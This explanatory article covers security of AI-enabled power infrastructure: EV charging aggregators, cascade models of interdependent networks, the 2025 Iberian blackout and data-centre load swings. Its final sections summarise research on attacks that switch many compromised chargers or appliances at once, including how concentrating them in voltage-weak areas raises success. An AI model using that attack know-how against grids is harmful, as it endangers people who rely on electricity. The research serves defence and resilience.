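# Security of AI-enabled infrastructure: power grids, connected vehicles and automated resource control

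## The grid, connected vehicles, and the AI that allocates power between them

AI-enabled infrastructure is essential equipment, such as power grids, vehicles and communication networks, whose operation depends partly on AI software that forecasts, schedules or issues commands. Such equipment forms a cyber-physical system, in which software senses a physical process and acts on it, so a software fault can have a physical effect. For example, an error in the software that schedules car charging changes the load on cables and transformers.

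An electric car draws its energy from the grid, its charger receives instructions over a communication network, and that network's masts and data centres also run on electricity. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) distinguish three coupled layers in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, written for a task force of the engineering society IEEE. The physical layer generates, stores and delivers energy, the information layer carries measurements and commands, and the market layer is where companies trade energy and set prices.

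### The equipment and who runs it

A high-voltage transmission grid carries power across a country, and local distribution networks bring it to homes. A system operator balances supply and demand from a control room. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) does this for Great Britain, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) for about 90% of the Texas load, and the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) for most of California.

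These organisations use two kinds of computing system. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email and billing. Operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment. The lowest-level OT device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly runs pumps, valves, breakers or motors. Operators monitor and control remote equipment through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. The measurements they receive are incomplete and slightly inaccurate, so control-room software combines them to calculate the grid's most likely condition, a process called state estimation.

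Households own much of the equipment that now affects the balance between supply and demand. A distributed energy resource (DER) is a small generator, battery or controllable load on the local grid, such as rooftop solar or a car charger. Solar panels and batteries produce direct current; an inverter turns it into grid power and controls how the device behaves on the grid. Each device is too small for a national control room to notice, so a company called an aggregator controls many of them remotely and sells their combined flexibility. Kraken, a software company in the same group as the British retailer Octopus Energy, is one of the largest aggregators. Kraken's *Building the largest EV VPP in the world* (2025) reports a fleet of more than 270,000 devices with a combined capacity of 1.7 GW, slightly more than one of the 1.6 GW reactors under construction at Hinkley Point C. That is about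 6 kW per device, and most are electric cars or their chargers.

Most of these cars help the grid only by charging earlier or later. Vehicle-to-grid (V2G) also lets a parked car send power back to the grid. National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, ran a proof-of-concept V2G trial with Octopus in 2022.

### Why supply must match demand at every moment

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators must produce electricity at the rate customers consume it. The grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Generators on a grid turn in step and produce alternating current, which operators hold at 50 cycles per second (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, according to ev.energy's *Asset Metering Report*. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the spinning machines, which slow down, and frequency falls across the whole connected grid. When supply exceeds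 demand, the machines speed up and frequency rises.

Inertia is the energy stored in those heavy rotors. It slows the change in frequency caused by an imbalance, which gives other equipment time to act, but it cannot correct the imbalance. Reserves, which are batteries and power stations that can raise or lower their output within seconds or minutes, correct it. If frequency still falls below a set threshold, relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers (load shedding) to keep the rest of the grid running.

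Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters and have no rotor, so a grid that relies on them has less inertia unless someone adds it another way. Solar output also depends on the weather. The Engineer's *AI tool to boost National Grid ESO solar forecasts* explains that the operator therefore keeps reserve, often gas plants, ready for unexpected changes. A better forecast allows a smaller reserve. This is the commercial case for much of the AI in grid control, but it also makes the safety margin depend on the forecast.

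### One evening of charging

A driver in Britain comes home at six, plugs in the car and uses an app to ask for an 85% charge by 7:30 the next morning, but charging does not start.

NESO has already forecast the evening, partly using Quartz Solar, a machine-learning tool that combines satellite images with weather data. According to Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025), the tool predicts solar output up to 36 hours ahead and refines the prediction minute by minute. pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) reports that the control room uses the result to decide how much reserve to buy.

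The aggregator makes its own forecast of what its customers' homes and cars will consume and submits it to NESO before trading for the period closes. Its software then schedules each car's charging within the limits the driver has set. Most charging happens in the early hours of the morning because wholesale power is cheap then.

Suppose that wind output falls short at nine o'clock. NESO sends the aggregator an instruction through the Balancing Mechanism, the market in which it pays generators and consumers to change their plans at short notice. Howarth (2026) describes in *EV fleets participate in the UK grid's balancing mechanism* how the Kraken software takes the requested volume, recalculates the fleet's charging within minutes and sends new schedules to the devices, while still aiming to meet each driver's target.

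Kraken typically sends its commands to the manufacturer's cloud service, which relays them, although it uses an open charger protocol where it can. The commands reach the device over home broadband or, for a car with its own SIM card, a mobile network. In NESO's *Trial of Small Aggregated Assets BMU in the Balancing Mechanism*, the first with home chargers, devices responded within two minutes on average, and the fleet missed the requested level by an average of 12%. The trial unit had a capacity of only 3 MW, and NESO expected forecasting and dispatch to improve with experience.

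Control room operators see one number for the whole fleet. NESO's *BM Operational Metering Changes for Small-Scale Aggregated Assets* (2026) requires each household device to supply a reading at least every 30 seconds, and the aggregator to combine these readings into a total that refreshes every second and is accurate to 1%. Typical household devices are accurate only to about 10%, but averaging can make the total more accurate. If the errors of different meters are independent, the percentage error of a total over N similar devices shrinks with the square root of N, so a hundred devices bring 10% down to about 1%. For the same reason, NESO requires each device to take its readings at a random second, unrelated to its postcode or any other characteristic. Errors from a software fault common to every meter of one make would not be independent, so they would not average out, however large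 the fleet.

### The layers of a control network

Engineers usually describe an industrial control network with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels from the physical process up to office systems. In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) that gives examples of AI at each level.

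| Purdue level | What is there | Examples of AI use in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that flag anomalies, balance load or maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA and operator screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
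| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past measurements, production management | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and enterprise systems | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of OT and IT data for threats |

Predictive models belong mostly to levels 0 to 3, and language models to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the lower levels. The agencies describe their examples as both established and potential, so the table shows where AI can be used, not how many installations exist.

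Home charging doesn't fit the Purdue model well, because the model assumes that one organisation owns the stack and can put barriers between its levels. A charger is a field device with a local controller, but it gets its schedule over the public internet from one company's cloud servers, by way of a second company's cloud. The guidance recommends designs that send data out of the control network without giving outside systems access to it, but remote charging control requires that access.

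### Which kinds of AI operators use

"AI" in this field covers at least five different techniques, and they differ in what happens when they go wrong.

The most established use of AI on the grid is prediction, in which a model estimates a quantity and a person or another system acts on the estimate. Quartz Solar has been live in NESO's control room since 2025. Its developer credits it with halving large errors and saving at least £30 million a year, but the announcement includes no independent figures from NESO. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two tools in current use, one for forecasting battery charge and large flexible loads and one for detecting anomalies in market prices. Forecasting household flexibility is at an earlier stage. NESO ran its CrowdFlex trials with over 100,000 customers and is using them to build two models to help the control room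 predict and buy that flexibility.

An optimiser searches for the best plan under stated limits. It need not learn anything, and it typically fails by correctly solving a badly posed problem. Aggregators use optimisation every night to schedule charging. On the transmission grid, researchers are trying optimisers on a harder task, choosing which lines to open so that power flows around a congested spot. The alternative is redispatch, in which the operator pays power stations to change their output. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) reports a test on historical situations in the German grid, with a network of roughly 3,000 nodes and up to five line openings. Simulated redispatch fell by about 7%. However, the German operators pointed out that some of the proposed actions might not be worth the effort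 of coordinating them, which the software had not taken into account. Staff also have limited time for this step, about 45 minutes in Germany and less than 30 in Belgium, so *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) concludes that a usable tool must deliver results within 15 minutes.

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning choose the actions themselves, following a rule learned by trial and error in simulation. Their use on transmission grids is still at the research stage. For example, *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) addresses a benchmark from the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions.

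Language models work with text, so they are useful for the paperwork of grid control but unreliable for its arithmetic. In 2025, CAISO began a pilot that applies one to requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) describes a tool that flags anomalies in these requests and suggests next steps, while operators make the final decision. Khuhro (2026) reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the tool is now in production and analyses over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before a review that takes around 40 hours of analysts' time per day of outages. Khuhro is a senior vice president of the tool's vendor, so the claim deserves some caution. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a US national laboratory's tool for interpreting SCADA alarms, which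 runs on local computers without an outside cloud.

Agents are programs that work towards a goal without waiting for a prompt at each step. The Californian tool includes several, including one that writes nightly reports and another that monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Both only inform people. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) studies an agent for a transmission control room, which is also meant for decision support and is at the research stage.

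Verdantix, a consultancy, similarly finds in its *Market Insight* that adoption is accelerating in forecasting and planning but is limited in autonomous real-time control. One exception is fault isolation, for which grid operators already use AI, according to Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory paper, though they name no operator. Car charging is probably the clearest exception. No person could approve thousands of new schedules within two minutes, so software commands the equipment directly. Automation has thus gone furthest in controlling the smallest devices, which the operator sees only as a total.

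### Safety, security and control

Safety, in the agencies' guidance, means that equipment does not harm people or property. Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it. The two usually support each other, since blocking a forged command can prevent a fire, but they can conflict.

Suppose a street's transformer overheats on a cold night and the network company orders the car chargers to stop. For security, the chargers reject any command whose digital signature they cannot verify. If the certificate behind the signature has expired, they reject the genuine order too, and the transformer keeps heating up. Accepting every stop order would protect the transformer, but it would also let anyone able to send one halt charging in the whole street.

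The evening of charging leaves open how such a system fails and who controls it. It can fail through a wrong forecast, a lost connection, false data, a fault that many devices share, or a deliberate attack. The driver owns the car, but the manufacturer can change its software remotely through an over-the-air update, the aggregator sets its schedule, and a mobile operator may carry the command. Utilities are in a similar position with AI. Stewart and colleagues observe that smaller ones often buy products with built-in models and lack the bargaining power to have them changed. The allied agencies add that a supplier based abroad may have to obey its own government against a customer's interests. Regulation of intermediary companies is only starting. The UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems Programme* still describes the licensing of load controllers, the firms that switch household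 devices remotely, as a future step.

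## How a failure in one infrastructure brings down another

A power cut shuts down a mobile mast once its battery is empty, and a charging company can then no longer reach the cars that connect through it. If the grid's staff or equipment also need the mast, the grid and the mast are interdependent, and a failure can pass back and forth between them.

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, divided dependencies between infrastructures into four kinds. A physical dependency exists when one infrastructure consumes what another produces. Masts, chargers and traffic signals all need electricity, and a power cut has stopped robotaxis in the street. A cyber dependency exists when one infrastructure relies on information from another, such as the schedule an aggregator sends to a car. A geographic dependency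 requires only a shared location, so a flood can disable both a substation and the telephone exchange next door. Logical dependencies cover all other cases and usually involve human decisions, rules or prices. When a railway cancels its trains, more people drive and the queues at public chargers grow, although no cable or data link connects the two. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) observes that most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber dependencies and tend to neglect logical ones.

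### A model of two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) gave the best-known mathematical account of interdependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, published in *Nature* in 2010. They imagine a power network A, whose nodes are power stations, and a communication network B, whose nodes are the computers that control the stations. Links within each network are random, with an average of k per node. Each node in A depends on one particular node in B, and vice versa.

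A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to its own network's giant component, the single connected cluster that contains a sizeable share of all nodes. Suppose damage leaves a random share p of the nodes in A intact. The loss breaks A into pieces, and nodes in the small pieces stop working. Their partners in B stop too, which breaks up B and stops more nodes in A. This repeats until no more nodes stop.

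The size of what remains follows from a short argument. Take a single network first, and let S be the share of its nodes that still work at the end. A node works if it escaped the damage, which has probability p, and if at least one of its links leads to the giant component. In a large random network the chance that none does is exp(−kS), so

S = p(1 − exp(−kS)).

In the coupled case a node needs a link to the giant component in A, and its partner needs one in B. The wiring of the two networks is independent, so the probabilities multiply. The surviving share P therefore satisfies

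P = p(1 − exp(−kP))².

The square in the second equation makes the collapse sudden. When S is small, the right-hand side of the first equation is close to pkS, so a working cluster can exist as long as pk is greater than 1, and it shrinks smoothly to nothing as p falls to 1/k. When P is small, the right-hand side of the second equation is close to pk²P², which is far smaller than P. A very small working cluster cannot sustain itself, so the cluster is either fairly large or absent. Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that the large cluster disappears at p = 2.4554/k, when it still contains a fraction 1.2564/k of all nodes.

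With four links per node, the coupled networks collapse once p falls below 0.614, a loss of about 39% of nodes. A single network survives until the loss reaches 75%. Solving the two equations for k = 4 gives these results:

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | none |
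| 70% | 9% | none |
| 75% | none | none |

At 20% damage, the coupling causes little extra damage, so a mild failure is hardly any guide to how close the threshold is. Just past the threshold, the collapse takes many rounds. With 39% removed, the working share is 54% after the first round, 45% after the second and 41% after the third, and it keeps falling to zero.

Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, hold a single network together when nodes fail at random. Buldyrev and colleagues also show that this protection weakens in coupled networks, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and stop working when that node fails. For the same average number of links, coupled networks whose nodes vary more in their number of links therefore collapse after fewer random failures.

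### Why real grids behave differently

In the model, failure spreads through lost connections, but electricity behaves differently. When a line fails, its power shifts at once to parallel paths according to the laws of circuits, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) concludes that any study of such coupled systems must include the power flow equations. Another limitation is that the model's communication nodes can fail and take power stations down with them, but they never help to stop a cascade.

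Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, a study that appeared in a journal in 2017, tested how much these omissions matter. They took a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, attached a communication network to a varying share of its nodes, and knocked out 5% of the nodes at random. Where a working data path existed, a control centre could see overloaded lines and order quick cuts in supply or demand to relieve them. Korkali and colleagues then compared three assumptions about what happens when something fails:

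- Communication nodes have reliable batteries and keep working through a power failure. More coupling made the grid more robust.
- A communication node fails with a probability equal to the share of local demand that has lost power. More coupling still made the grid more robust, and full coupling was best.
- Generators and loads stop the moment their communication node fails. More coupling made the grid less robust, as in the Buldyrev model.

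Korkali and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic because industry practice is to prevent that kind of link. A simple calculation supports their criticism. The Polish network has about 2.4 links per node. For two random networks that sparse, the Buldyrev threshold is slightly above 1, so they would collapse without any damage. The Buldyrev model's percentages therefore cannot be read as forecasts for any real grid.

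These simulations imply that coupling is harmful if losing the control signal stops the power equipment, and helpful if it does not. An engineer can check this for each device, such as a charger or a substation, by finding out what it does when its data link fails and how long the link's battery lasts. The finding that coupling can help is limited, because Korkali and colleagues simulated random failures and a control centre whose orders were always the best available. They did not simulate an attacker who sends false orders over the same links, although they acknowledge that automation lets an attack reach more equipment.

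### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. A Spanish government inquiry examined the system operator, the control centres and the generating plants. It found security weaknesses, but no evidence at any of these levels that a cyber incident caused the blackout (La Moncloa, *Government of Spain presents the report on the causes of the blackout*, 2025). The chair of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, told reporters that its own investigation had found no such evidence either (Insurance Journal, 2025). ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists electrical and regulatory causes, none of which involves AI.

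The blackout began with a voltage problem. Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place on a connected grid. Operators adjust it with reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between power sources and the electric and magnetic fields of lines and machines without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. High-voltage lines themselves supply reactive power when they are lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage.

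In the half hour before the collapse, power flows on the Iberian grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded and pushed voltage up. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's 472-page report, large wind and solar plants then cut their output by about 500 MW, starting at 12:32. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they also absorbed less reactive power and voltage rose further.

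Generators disconnect automatically when voltage gets too high, to prevent damage. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across several provinces about a second later. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the plants still connected. At 12:33:19 the Iberian Peninsula began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France tripped. The rest of the European grid was undisturbed, apart from a small area of southern France.

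Several weaknesses had removed the safety margin that might have stopped this loop. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, but generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, and some were set to disconnect at lower voltages. Conventional power stations often regulated voltage less than the rules required. Spain also had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

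Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not help, because it responds to falling frequency, and disconnecting customers does not lower a high voltage. The panel's simulations also indicate that more inertia would not have kept Iberia in step with Europe. This matters because public debate after a blackout on a sunny day easily turns to the lack of spinning machines. The panel's remedies mostly concern control: letting wind and solar plants respond to voltage, automating the reactors and checking the protection settings. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes these solutions as already technologically deployable.

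#### How the power cut spread to other networks

During the Iberian blackout, trains stopped with passengers aboard and traffic signals went dark. The Portugal News (2025) reported that Portugal's civil aviation authority later called for the organisations that work at airports to rehearse energy and technology failures together. Mobile networks failed more gradually. *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, an analysis by the mobile operators' association GSMA, reports that Portuguese sites without backup power went off at once, while the others switched to batteries or generators just as demand for calls and data surged. INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* puts the battery life of Portuguese base stations at two to eight hours, and parts of the country were without power for up to twelve hours. Mobile service returned in the same order as the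 electricity, in Porto before Lisbon. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, reported that the telecoms regulator found the failure had impeded emergency calls and communication between the emergency services.

The loss of telecoms then slowed the repair of the grid. To restart a dead grid, operators either bring in power from a neighbour or perform a black start, in which a power station starts without outside supply and energises a small island of the grid around it. Spain did both, but several islands failed and had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. The transmission operators' own voice systems kept working, but those of local network companies and power stations failed, which made the work harder to coordinate. Portugal's grid was fully back shortly after midnight and Spain's transmission system at about 4 a.m. The panel recommends that grid operators and key power stations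 have at least 24 hours of voice and data links that do not depend on public telecoms.

Power and telecoms in Iberia thus depended on each other, as in the Buldyrev model, but failure spread between them at a different speed. The collapse took about 90 seconds and stayed within the power system. Batteries delayed the telecoms failure for hours, so it prolonged the blackout instead of widening it. Longer-lasting batteries at the right sites would weaken this mutual dependence, and installing them would be much easier than redesigning either network.

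### Data centres that leave the grid together

AI makes the power grid and data centres more dependent on each other. Data centres that train and run AI models are large new loads on the grid, and some of the software that makes forecasts for the grid or controls its customers' devices runs in data centres.

The backup power that protects a data centre from a grid fault can cause a new disturbance on the grid. When the incoming voltage dips, an uninterruptible power supply switches the computers to batteries, and the grid instantly loses a large load. One fault on a transmission line can cause a dip across a whole region, and many data centres may switch to batteries at once. Supply then exceeds demand, and both frequency and voltage rise. This is a common-mode failure, in which many units fail together because they share a component, a supplier, a model or a signal. In July 2024 a group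 of data centres in northern Virginia dropped off the grid together after a transmission line fault.

NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability standards in North America, has since treated this as a general problem. NERC (2026) acknowledges that planning studies had not predicted the load losses. It questioned grid companies in a first alert in September 2025 and found that most lacked adequate procedures for such loads. On 4 May 2026 it issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which covers AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres. EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* lists the equipment that can cut demand abruptly, including cooling drives, backup generator controls and battery systems. This equipment can also restore demand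 abruptly.

NERC is also concerned about loads that swing up and down without disconnecting. Thousands of chips training one model tend to compute and then exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* cites a 2025 paper by dozens of scientists, some from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, which warned that such swings can physically damage grid equipment. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the organisation has observed both sudden load reductions and significant oscillations, which happen within seconds and leave operators little or no room to respond.

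The alert sets out seven actions, which Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* summarises as better models of these loads, tests before connection, faster fault recording and studies of ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. NERC writes that companies "must" carry them out, but *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the actions are not mandatory standards and that companies face no penalty for ignoring them. The alert also went to grid companies, but the equipment that disconnects belongs to data-centre owners. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) proposes to address this by registering large computational loads and making them subject to reliability standards, which would need approval from the federal energy regulator.

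The grid's dependence on computing is less well documented. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count cloud providers as part of the supply chain of any AI system and argue that a fault in a cloud provider or a shared model could affect many otherwise independent operators at once. They support this with a constructed scenario in a transmission control room, not a real incident. The damage from a cloud failure would depend on what the cloud controls. An operator who loses a solar forecast can buy more reserve. Cars that lose their charging schedule follow whatever fallback their makers programmed, and if thousands then start charging at once, the data centre's failure spreads to the grid. A control-room tool that runs on local computers avoids this problem if its building has backup power.

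## How many small devices acting together disturb the grid

A home charger draws about 7 kW, and the effect of 400,000 of them on the grid depends on whether they switch independently or together. If each is independently on or off with equal probability, the group draws 1.4 GW on average, and the total typically varies by only about 2 MW because cars that start charging offset cars that stop. If a single cause switches all 400,000 on from idle, demand jumps by 2.8 GW (400,000 × 7 kW), more than a thousand times the random variation.

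Grid operators rely on changes in individual customers' demand largely offsetting one another. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) explains that operators forecast demand by assuming customers as a group will behave much as they did before at the same time of day, in the same season and weather. That assumption fails when many devices respond to a shared cause, such as an attacker, a faulty software update or a fallback setting common to thousands of cars. The physical effect on the grid is the same in each case.

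### How fast the frequency moves

When 2.8 GW of new demand appears, how quickly the generators' rotors slow down depends on how much energy they hold. Let S be the combined rated power of the generators turning in step. Let H, the inertia constant, be the number of seconds for which the rotors' stored energy could supply that power. At the normal frequency f0, the rotors therefore hold an energy of H × S. The energy of a spinning mass grows with the square of its speed, and the speed is proportional to the frequency f, so at any other frequency the stored energy is

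E = H × S × (f / f0)².

Let dP be generation minus demand. Power is energy per second, so dP is also the rate at which E changes. Differentiating E, and setting f equal to f0 because the frequency has not yet moved, gives

dP = 2 × H × S × (df/dt) / f0,

which rearranges to

df/dt = f0 × dP / (2 × H × S).

Here df/dt is the initial rate of change of frequency in hertz per second. It is negative when devices switch on and positive when they switch off.

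How much a given number of devices disturbs a grid depends on the grid's size. In an isolated 50 Hz system with S = 30 GW and H = 4 seconds, the 400,000 chargers make the frequency fall at 50 × 2.8 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.58 Hz per second. If nothing reacted, the frequency would fall by 1 Hz in 1.7 seconds. On a 300 GW system with the same H, which is roughly the scale of continental Europe, the rate is about 0.06 Hz per second and the same fall would take 17 seconds.

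The equation also shows that halving H doubles the rate, which makes a grid more sensitive. A battery or vehicle-to-grid car that switches from full discharge to full charge changes the balance by twice its rating, so 400,000 such cars at 7 kW could cause a swing of 5.6 GW. A grid restarting after a blackout is also more sensitive because it consists of small islands, each with a small S. In simulations by Soltan and colleagues, a sudden 10 to 20% rise in demand was enough to disrupt such a restart.

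### What reserves and load shedding do next

The equation describes only the first instant, before reserves respond. If the reserves are large enough, the frequency levels off somewhat below normal, and slower controls bring it back over the following minutes.

If the reserves are too small or too slow, relays automatically disconnect some of the demand, which is called load shedding. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) lists the settings used in Texas. Relays disconnect 5% of demand when the frequency reaches 59.3 Hz, 15% in total at 58.9 Hz and 25% in total at 58.3 Hz. They have to act early because generators disconnect to protect themselves after two seconds at 58 Hz or immediately at 57.5 Hz, and each one that disconnects makes the shortage worse. On a 60 Hz system with the same S and H as the 30 GW example, the 400,000 chargers would bring the frequency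 to 59.3 Hz in one second if no reserve responded.

When many devices switch off at once, the frequency rises and load shedding cannot help. Generators must reduce their output or disconnect, and in Texas they disconnect immediately at 61.8 Hz.

Grid operators size their reserves to cover a specific sudden loss. The grid of Continental Europe carries enough fast reserve to cover the loss of 3 GW of generation or demand, roughly the output of two large nuclear units. According to Huang and colleagues, Texas holds at least 2.7 GW in case two nuclear units fail together. If the grid was in a normal state beforehand, the reserves alone should contain any loss up to the size they were designed for. A larger loss may force operators to disconnect customers, but it does not automatically cause a blackout. The 2.8 GW in the example is just below the European limit, which about 430,000 chargers would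 exceed.

### The dispute over connected appliances

Soltan and colleagues called the deliberate version of this event "manipulation of demand via IoT" (MadIoT), where IoT is the internet of things, or everyday devices with a network connection. They assumed that an attacker already controlled many air conditioners, water heaters and similar appliances, and simulated the effect on the grid.

The frequency simulations used a small standard grid model with nine nodes and 315 MW of demand. A sudden rise in demand of about 30% pushed the frequency below 58.2 Hz, where the modelled generators disconnect, and the whole grid shut down in under ten seconds. A rise of about 20% pushed the frequency below that limit when inertia was low but not when it was high.

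In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise in demand overloaded lines and set off a cascade that ended with 263 failed lines and 86% of demand without power. The rise was 210 MW, equivalent to switching on about 210,000 air conditioners. The same 1% rise in a model of the 2004 grid caused one line failure and no outage, because fewer lines were already heavily loaded.

Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully modelled the controls that limit the damage after a first failure, so the cascades they simulated may be a worst case. They also noted that air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes a sudden jump in demand harder to produce.

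Huang and colleagues simulated the missing protection, including load shedding, the disconnection of generators at unsafe frequencies, voltage protection and the delay before a relay disconnects an overloaded line. On the nine-node model, a 15% rise in demand disconnected every generator when they left out load shedding, but when they included it, the grid lost 15% of its demand and kept all its generators.

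They then used a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes and about 82 GW of demand. Their results are below, with each change also expressed as an equivalent number of 7 kW chargers.

| Sudden change in demand | Power | Equivalent in 7 kW chargers | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | 0.8 GW | 118,000 | Frequency falls to about 59.9 Hz; no protection acts |
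| 10% rise | 8.2 GW | 1.2 million | Load shedding cuts 5% of demand; no further failures |
| 30% rise | 24.7 GW | 3.5 million | Load shedding acts three times; parts of the grid drift apart in frequency, but there is no blackout |
| 30% fall | 24.7 GW | 3.5 million | Generators supplying a quarter of output disconnect; frequency returns close to 60 Hz |

The Polish result surprised Huang and colleagues. Grid operators must meet the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to keep running after the loss of any single component, such as a large power station. A 1% rise in demand spread over a whole country is usually a smaller disturbance than such a loss, so the researchers concluded that the Polish model probably did not meet the criterion.

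This is a strong objection to the claim that 1% is enough, but it is less reassuring about larger changes. The grid survived a 10% rise in demand, but customers using about 4 GW were still cut off. Huang and colleagues called the 10% case pessimistic because it would take more than eight million air conditioners. Car chargers are about seven times as powerful, so 1.2 million could cause the same rise. The simulations also assumed that every protective device works as configured, and Huang and colleagues point out that some past blackouts occurred because one did not. The operator required them to keep the grid's identity and layout confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

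#### When the change is concentrated in one area

Both teams had assumed that the change in demand was spread evenly over the grid. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah questioned that assumption in *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022). Cardenas had also worked on the reassuring 2019 study, so he was partly testing his own conclusion.

A simulation of attacks on the New England grid used a 39-node model with a base demand of 6.1 GW, nine kinds of protection, and the controllers that regulate generators' frequency and voltage. Changes in demand spread evenly across the grid rarely caused a blackout, which confirmed the result of Huang and colleagues. But when the attacker had 150,000 devices of 3 kW each available and switched on only those in areas where the voltage was already close to unstable, the success rate reached 90%.

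The reason is that power shortages can be local. Distant generators raise their output, but long lines cannot carry enough of it to the area that is short, where voltage collapses within seconds. Load shedding removes demand evenly across the whole grid, so most of the reduction happens outside that area. The equation for df/dt cannot represent this failure because it models the grid as a single rotating mass and has no voltage terms.

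Car chargers may make the voltage problem worse. *Electric Vehicle Attack Impact on Power Grid Operation* (2021) argues that they draw more reactive power than ordinary household loads and can therefore disturb the grid more per kilowatt.

The 90% figure applies to an attacker who knows the grid's layout and current condition. Of the 9,139 possible combinations of three nodes in the model, only five or six gave a reasonable chance of success, so an attacker choosing at random would almost always fail. Shekari and colleagues found that a 5% error in the attacker's data on generation and consumption reduced performance by about 26%. The model grid is also small, with less than a tenth of the peak demand of Texas. Its 150,000 devices make up 450 MW, or about 7% of the model's demand, and estimates for a larger grid should use that percentage.

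The study suggests that shedding load near the shortage would be a better defence than shedding it evenly, although Shekari and colleagues warn that operators may struggle to locate an attack quickly.

### Solar panels and batteries

Switching off 2.8 GW of solar power has the same effect on the balance between supply and demand as switching on 2.8 GW of chargers, but the timing can be worse. Solar output peaks around midday, when it displaces conventional power stations, so the grid may have the least inertia just when the most solar power can be lost. Installed capacity gives only the upper limit of the disturbance, because the same panels supply nothing at night.

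*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (Davidson, Müller-Mienack et al., 2025), written by staff at the consultancy and certification company DNV for the industry association SolarPower Europe, assessed this risk. According to Euronews (2025), it found that a targeted compromise of 3 GW of generating capacity could have serious implications for the European grid, and that more than a dozen Western and non-Western manufacturers each control significantly more than that. Continental Europe's grid is designed to withstand a sudden loss of 3 GW. Beyond that, the planned reserves may not be enough, though a blackout would not be certain.

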